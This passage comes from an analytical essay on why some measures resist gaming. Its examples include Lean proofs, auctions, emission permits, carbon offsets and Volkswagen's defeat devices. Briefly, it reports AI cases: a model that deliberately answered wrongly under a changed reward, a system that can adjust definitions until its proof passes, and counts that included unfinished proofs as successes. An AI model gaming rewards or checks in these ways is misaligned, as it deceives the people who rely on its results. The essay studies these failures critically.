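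Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They argue that the written proof needs ordinary peer review because the Lean code shows only that the theorem is true, though they don't say the written proof is wrong. Mathematicians read proofs partly to learn methods they can use elsewhere, so errors in the written proof would matter even if the theorem is true.

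The number of theorems a proof checker accepts is a much worse measure than whether it accepts a particular theorem. *ProofVMM* describes an AI agent that contributed to a shared project on the platform Prove2Me. The kernel accepted 21 of the agent's supporting theorems, but none of them helped prove the project's target. The agent had spent part of its effort on results about the number 1,152 because it had misread what that number counted.

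### Reading the statement

Most safeguards against a wrong statement depend on people. In December 2025 Rute called for "challenge files", in which someone states an open problem in Lean and leaves the proof blank. Anyone can inspect the statement before a solution exists, and comparator can check that a later proof hasn't changed it. In the same discussion, the mathematician Boris Alexeev called mistranslated statements the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

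Timothy Chow pointed out in reply that a famous conjecture is easier to protect than a minor lemma in a new paper. Many experts may read the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, while perhaps only a referee will read the lemma.

On the Xena Project blog, Kevin Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. A computer can answer the last three, but answering the first can take a lot of work. For example, the AI company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof, and the meaning of its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate of them.

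He says the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. An accidental mistake would probably have made the theorem false, as in the Fermat example. But this is weaker evidence when the same AI system writes both the definitions and the proof, because it may keep adjusting the definitions until the proof works. The challenge file prevents this by fixing the statement in advance.

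In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven Lean experts support a large effort to translate mathematics into Lean but warn against haste, because they think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### Gamed, or repaired?

Errors are possible even when a proof passes Lean's checks. The kernel and a second checker both accepted an invalid proof, and DeepSeek had already counted unfinished proofs among its model's successes.

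Still, the measure recovered unusually well. A short proof of a contradiction settles whether the kernel has a bug, and programmers can then look for the faulty lines, whereas people at a school that suspects coaching may argue for years about whether its test scores are inflated. Old results also remain open to correction, unlike a bet settled at a manipulated price, because anyone can run last year's proof through this year's kernel. One of the new kernels checks the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

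These repairs depend on somebody noticing the flaw. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture was bound to attract attention, and Kumar published it openly. A false proof of an obscure lemma that everyone already believes would attract much less attention, especially if its author were paid for each accepted proof. When someone proposed cash rewards for Lean proofs in 2024, the researcher Mario Carneiro objected that they would encourage people to find and abuse bugs, and Voss replied that this might not be a bad thing.

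## What do the measures that held up have in common?

In every measure that held up, participants' reward depends on something they can't easily change. That isn't enough by itself, and the other features that helped vary from measure to measure. The best evidence comes from pairs of nearly identical measures in which one worked and the other failed.

### Near-identical measures with different results

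The cleanest comparison is between two rewards used to train a language model. When Tan and colleagues doubled the weight on Brier's penalty and changed nothing else, the model stopped giving correct answers on one set of mathematics questions, though not on another. Both rewards favoured reporting confidence honestly, but the model could get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly only when the penalty was doubled.

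First-price and second-price auctions can have the same bidders and the same sealed envelopes, and differ only in what the winner pays. A proof shows that this difference causes bidders to bid differently, but feedback matters too. Programs that bid low against each other in first-price auctions stopped doing so when they got better feedback.

Polymarket switched the settlement of its five-minute Bitcoin contract from a single price reading to a 60-second average and left the rest of the contract the same. Large late bursts of orders still occurred, but they no longer changed who won. The two versions ran in different months, and publicity before the switch may have scared some traders off. Fear alone can't explain the result, though, because the bursts continued.

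LIBOR and SOFR are the least informative pair. The data, the formula and the kind of loan all changed at once, after regulators had already fined banks heavily, so we can't tell from SOFR's better record which change mattered most.

In each pair, the version that failed let participants gain by changing something they controlled. Depending on the pair, they could change their bid, give a deliberately wrong answer, move the price at one instant, or adjust an estimate that nobody had to trade on.

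### Eight protective features

The earlier cases suggest eight features that protect a measure. Each of them has also been present in a case where something went wrong.

If honesty is participants' best strategy under the payment rule, they gain nothing by looking for weaknesses in it. But Google could still favour its own exchange even when every advertiser bid honestly. If the outcome depends on something participants can't easily change, they can't make a false report come true. Forecasters can't make it rain, for example, but they still have a reason to exaggerate if they are scored by absolute error or want to please viewers.

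When a result can be checked completely and with little effort, anyone with a stake in it can reject it if it is false. Selfish miners can still collect more than their share of Bitcoin rewards, even though every block in the record passes its check. Costs that rise with the size of a distortion limit how far anyone will push it, but they do little against small distortions, and the winnings from a big enough side bet can cover the cost of a large one.

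When somebody can profit by correcting a distortion, the operator doesn't have to pay for all the policing. But whoever corrects it needs time and supplies, which sellers lacked in the Chicago wheat corner. Interchangeable units help because sellers can't skimp on hidden quality, but the narrow grade that made the wheat interchangeable also made it easier to corner.

An operator bound by published rules can't favour friends. FIDE applied its 400-point rule exactly as written, and strong players gained rating points from it. Finally, flaws do less damage when they are easy to see and quickly fixed, although a fix comes too late for anyone whose bet has already lost.

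The table compares LIBOR, which didn't hold up, with five measures that mostly have. A dash means the feature doesn't apply. The entries are rough judgements, and some are debatable.

| Feature | Second-price auction | Rain forecast with Brier score | SOFR | Bitcoin block | Lean proof | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is the best reply | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | No |
| Participants can't cheaply move what decides the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
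| Checking is cheap and complete | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Larger distortions cost more | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | No |
| Someone profits by correcting it | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Units have no unmeasured quality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rules bind the operator | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Flaws are visible and quickly repaired | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |

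All five surviving measures depend on a fact that the people being measured can't control, and this is the only row in the table with a "yes" for all five. For example, a bidder can't set the rival bid that fixes the price, and a miner can't choose a block's hash. All five also make it costly or useless to depart from that fact, though in different ways. The auction and the Brier score use a payment rule, SOFR relies on the expense of trading at a bad price, and Bitcoin and Lean reject whatever fails the check.

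Five cases are very few to support a list of eight features, and all five were chosen because they had held up. The list may describe these cases well but be useless for other measures, so it needs testing on new ones.

### Permits for sulphur dioxide

American power plants have traded permits to emit sulphur dioxide, a main cause of acid rain, since 1995. The government caps total emissions and issues permits that each cover one ton. A plant can sell the permits it doesn't need, so every plant has a reason to under-report its emissions. At the 2004 price of about $300 per permit, hiding 1,000 tons would have saved a plant about $300,000.

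Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte (2006), in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*, explain how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), where they worked, dealt with this. Coal-fired plants must measure the gas in their chimneys continuously and account for every hour of operation, including start-ups and breakdowns. When a meter fails, the plant must fill the gap with a substitute figure, which rises the more often the meter fails, so a plant is unlikely to benefit from switching off its meter when emissions are high.

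Technicians compare each meter with a reference method twice a year, or once if the meter is very accurate, which gives plants a reason to maintain their equipment. The test looks only for meters that read low, and if one reads significantly low, the plant must adjust its reported emissions upwards.

Congress set the penalty for exceeding the allowances by law, so the EPA can't waive it. In 2004 it was $2,963 a ton. Four of the 3,391 generating units in the scheme exceeded their allowances that year, by a total of 465 tons. They paid about $1.4 million in penalties, whereas allowances for those tons would have cost $139,500, and they had to make up the excess the following year. At those prices, hiding a ton would save a plant money on average only if its chance of being caught was below about 9%, not counting any extra fine for false reporting.

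Plants pay the people who test their meters, which is a weak point. The EPA and state agencies can send observers to the tests, and a company representative must sign the data under threat of fine or imprisonment. The EPA also runs statistical checks that it doesn't share with the plants, including one for a poor match between the heat going into a unit and the electricity coming out.

EPA's *2020 Power Sector Programs* (2023) reports that emissions in the programme had fallen to 778,000 tons by 2020, 95% below their 1990 level. EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023) reports that 100% of facilities had enough allowances in 2022. Later regulations and the switch from coal to gas account for part of the fall in emissions, and both reports come from the agency that runs the programme. But monitoring stations that no power plant controls, far from any chimney, have also recorded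 a large fall in the sulphate deposited by rain over the eastern United States.

Most of the eight features are present. Only 16% of the units in a closely related programme have continuous meters, but those units emit 99% of its sulphur dioxide, according to EPA's *Emission Controls and Monitoring* (2024). Two features are weak or missing. Nobody profits from exposing a false report, and a ton released upwind of a city uses the same allowance as a ton released where few people live.

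### A randomised trial in Surat

*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in India that separated the effect of installing a meter from the effect of attaching money to its readings. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, which ordered 318 coal-burning plants around the city of Surat to install continuous meters for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The regulator then randomly assigned 162 of the plants to a permit market and kept the other 156 under the old rules, which relied on occasional visits by inspectors.

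Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the others. Both groups had meters, so metering alone can't explain the difference. Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% had met the old standards before the trial. These are different tests, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The regulator had fined a couple of plants after the first period, which showed the others that it would enforce the rules.

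Part of the fall in emissions came from a cap that turned out to be stricter than the old rules, so the trial doesn't show what trading would achieve with a cap only as strict as those rules. The emissions figures also come from the plants' own meters, and only the plants in the market would have saved money by tampering with the meters.

Greenstone and colleagues know of one earlier market aimed at particulates, in Chile, which eventually disbanded. It regulated the capacity of boilers instead of their emissions because good meters were lacking. Plants got no credit for cleaning their exhaust or changing their fuel, although most particulate control happens after the fuel has burned.

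### Credits for pollution that never happened

A carbon credit usually represents a ton of greenhouse gas that a project has kept out of the air. To count credits, the developer subtracts actual emissions from a baseline, the emissions that would have occurred without the project. Instruments can measure actual emissions, but the developer has to estimate the baseline, and often has a lot of freedom in how.

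Suppose a developer says that a forest would lose 1,000 hectares without protection. With protection it loses 100, so the developer claims credit for saving 900. If the forest would have lost only 190 hectares without protection, the project saved 90, and nine tenths of the credits represent no saved forest. A better satellite photograph of the 100 lost hectares wouldn't correct this, because the error is in the estimate of what would have been lost without protection.

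*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combines studies of 2,346 projects, which cover about a fifth of all credits issued. It estimates that less than 16% of these credits represent real emission reductions, and that about 812 million of the 972 million credits probably don't.

| Type of project | Share of credits that were real | What went wrong |
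|---|---|---|
| Destroying the waste gas HFC-23 | 68% | Plants made more gas to destroy |
| Protecting forests | 25% | Developers overstated the threat |
| Destroying the waste gas SF₆ | 16% | Plants made far more gas to destroy |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overstated use and fuel savings |
| Wind farms in China | None detected | Developers would probably have built them anyway |
| Forest management in the US | None detected | Owners enrolled forests they already cut lightly |

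"None detected" means that the studies found no statistically significant reduction. Probst and colleagues counted these results as zero, which may be slightly harsh. But their estimate is generous in leaving out fires that later release the stored carbon and cases where two projects claim the same saving.

The waste-gas projects had the same problem as the cobra bounty, but the evidence for it is better. Some Russian plants abruptly produced more waste gas once they could earn credits by destroying it, and SF₆ waste reached up to 85 times the standard estimate. A plant can measure the gas it destroys accurately and still cheat by making more. Congress avoided this problem with sulphur dioxide by basing most free allowances on the fuel that plants had burned in 1985–87, before the law existed, so plants could not increase those allowances by burning more.

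The American forest owners didn't have to change anything or lie. The rules often set the baseline at the region's average carbon stock, and the owners who joined tended to have land they had harvested less than average for decades.

Cookstoves provide another close comparison, because developers hand out the same kind of stove under several sets of rules. Overstatement was least likely under the rules that require direct measurement of fuel use. The other rules rely on surveys, in which people may say what the developer hopes to hear, or on cooking tests, in which they may behave differently because someone is watching. In one randomised trial in India, 40% of households that got a new stove kept using the old one too, and the group as a whole burned no less wood.

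A newer synthesis is more favourable to the forest projects but finds greater over-crediting. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. Deforestation slowed in 36 of them, although the effect was statistically clear in only 12. Together, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support. According to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*, the typical project claimed about four times too much, and the overall figure is higher because nine projects with very large sales accounted for much of the excess.

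In one Peruvian project, for example, the developer predicted deforestation from a comparison area just outside the boundary. That area took an average of 14 hours to reach, compared with 26 for the project's forest, and people had already cleared more of it. Loggers and farmers were therefore more likely to go there, with or without the project.

Some in the industry blamed the evaluators' satellite maps, saying they missed deforestation that the projects' own maps showed. Swinfield and colleagues compared the two kinds of map inside the project areas, where both were available, and found that the evaluators' maps showed, if anything, more deforestation.

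Independent baselines are still estimates. When two research teams studied the same 26 forest projects, one estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other estimated 18.5%, and they agreed only moderately on which projects were best. Someone with no stake in the answer can set a baseline too high or too low, but a developer who earns money from a high baseline will tend to set it too high.

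### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

The emissions test for Volkswagen's diesel cars failed in another way. Regulators measured the exhaust with good instruments, and nobody had to guess a baseline, but the tests took place in a laboratory and followed a published routine. Volkswagen's software detected tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. University researchers exposed the gap by driving cars with portable meters on board, and in 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million vehicles had the software.

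When a power plant's meter runs every hour, there is no separate test for the operator to recognise. Checking is therefore complete only if it covers all the conditions that matter, or at least conditions that participants can't tell apart from the rest. The waste-gas projects show that the list should also require that participants can't change either the baseline or the reading.

The outcomes for permits, offsets and Volkswagen all fit the list, but this is weak evidence because anyone writing such a list today already knows those outcomes. The Surat trial is better evidence, though it tested only whether attaching permits and fines to a meter helps.

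### Remedies when the features are missing

Many organisations have to evaluate people without any of these safeguards. Manheim describes several ways to make a weak measure harder to game, though each has drawbacks.

One common feature is secrecy. Staff who understand the goal but don't know how their employer will measure it can do little except pursue the goal. Secrecy works best the first time, because people infer what counts after a few rounds of bonuses. It also fails if staff don't understand the goal, because the rewards then look arbitrary, or if the managers who keep the secret gain from high scores.

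Randomisation reduces the benefit of gaming a measure without hiding the rules. Suppose a school teaches five subjects and an inspector tests one, chosen at random at the end of the year. Coaching pupils for the test in a single subject then has only a one-in-five chance of helping. The measure also becomes noisier, since a good school may be tested on its weakest subject. Manheim adds that people may see a random reward as unfair and lose motivation.

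Using several measures reduces the pressure on each. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, nothing else counts towards it. Adding even a crude count of hours spent on art gives the school some reason to keep art lessons. But the measures need different weaknesses. Tests in ten subjects are no safer than tests in two if pupils can cheat on all of them, and they take up more teaching time.

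An evaluator can also choose the measure, or its weights, after the work is done, and discard any figure that people have obviously manipulated. This discourages gaming, since nobody can be sure which figures will count. But the feedback comes late, and an evaluator with this much freedom can reward favourites or justify a decision already made. Judgement by colleagues can catch sloppy work that a count of finished tasks would miss, but it also takes time and rewards flattery.

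Secrecy and judgement after the fact both shift control from participants to the operator. This strengthens one feature on the list but weakens another, so both methods suit an operator whom people already trust. Manheim suggests limiting the damage by announcing the procedure beforehand and letting an outsider apply it.

Swinfield and colleagues want something similar for forests. Certifiers would issue credits only after comparing outcomes in the project with those in matched forests elsewhere. Developers couldn't pick a flattering comparison area, because someone else would select it by a fixed method. The EPA publishes the rules for calculating how many allowances a plant owes, but keeps secret some of the checks it uses to choose which plants to inspect. Operators can therefore work out what honest operation will cost without being sure which false reports would escape notice.

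### Does gaming just move to the edges?

A sceptic could still argue that protecting a measure well merely moves the gaming elsewhere, to the rules, the referee or the settlement. Plenty of examples support this. Google ran the auction, so it didn't need to change anyone's bid to game it. Polymarket's traders moved the price of Bitcoin without touching the rules, and Lean can correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem.

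But the total amount of gaming isn't fixed. An attack at the edge also takes effort or money, and it's worthwhile only if the edge is weak. After Polymarket changed its settlement rule, the manipulators' profits on the five-minute contract almost disappeared. Some of those traders may have found another contract to exploit, which wouldn't show up in the figures for this one. A power plant that bribes the technician who tests its meter must still report hourly emissions consistent with the fuel it burns and the electricity it generates, and must repeat the bribe at the next test.

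Protecting the centre also changes who is able to cheat. In a second-price auction, for example, the main suspects are the operator and bidders who collude, rather than every bidder. A few suspects are easier to watch than thousands, but an operator can do much more harm than a single bidder.

The sceptic is right when the unmetered part of a measure matters as much as the metered part. With carbon credits, the baseline determines most of the payment, so even perfect metering of the rest of the project achieves little. Researchers can check for this by measuring the goal separately, as they did with rain monitors for sulphur and portable meters for Volkswagen. If the goal hasn't improved, the security of the official measure doesn't matter.

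### Teaching, care and other hard cases

The other objection is that these features are rarest where people most need good measures. Coaching can easily raise test scores, and no investor can profit by correcting the price of an undervalued education. A care home can reduce falls by discouraging residents from walking, which leaves them weaker. On this view, the features explain why wheat is easy to measure but are little help in measuring nursing care.

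Some of these features can be developed where they don't yet exist. When the EPA wrote its monitoring rules in 1993, few plants measured the flow of gas through their chimneys, and nobody knew whether the meters could be accurate to within 10%. The agency allowed an error of 15% until the end of 1999 and 10% after that, though many who commented on the rules thought the tighter limit was impossible. Schakenbach and colleagues report that the average error in 2000 was 3.3%. In 2010, India had no technical standards for continuous smoke meters. Researchers and regulators helped to create the standards, the meters and the trading platform before the Surat market opened in 2019.

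The same effort might work for parts of teaching and care. An outside examiner can test whether a child can read an unfamiliar page, and a pharmacy can check whether a care home gave out the right medicines. Such checks are worth having if nobody mistakes them for measures of the whole job and the rewards tied to them are weak enough that staff don't neglect the rest.

The sulphur engineers had an advantage, though, because the gas was there in the chimney and they only needed a better instrument to measure it. No instrument can show how a pupil would have turned out with another teacher. Researchers can estimate a teaching method's average effect by comparing large groups, preferably assigned at random, but they can't learn much from that about one teacher's effect on one child. Paying teachers according to such an estimate would create some of the same problems as paying forest developers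 according to a baseline.

For these cases, Manheim takes seriously the option of not measuring at all, and cites research by Imran Rasul and colleagues in which civil services worked better when officials had more autonomy. That result may not apply to schools or care homes, and without measurement, neglect can go unnoticed for years. An organisation that stops using a bad measure still needs a way to find problems, such as inspectors who visit unannounced and talk to residents.
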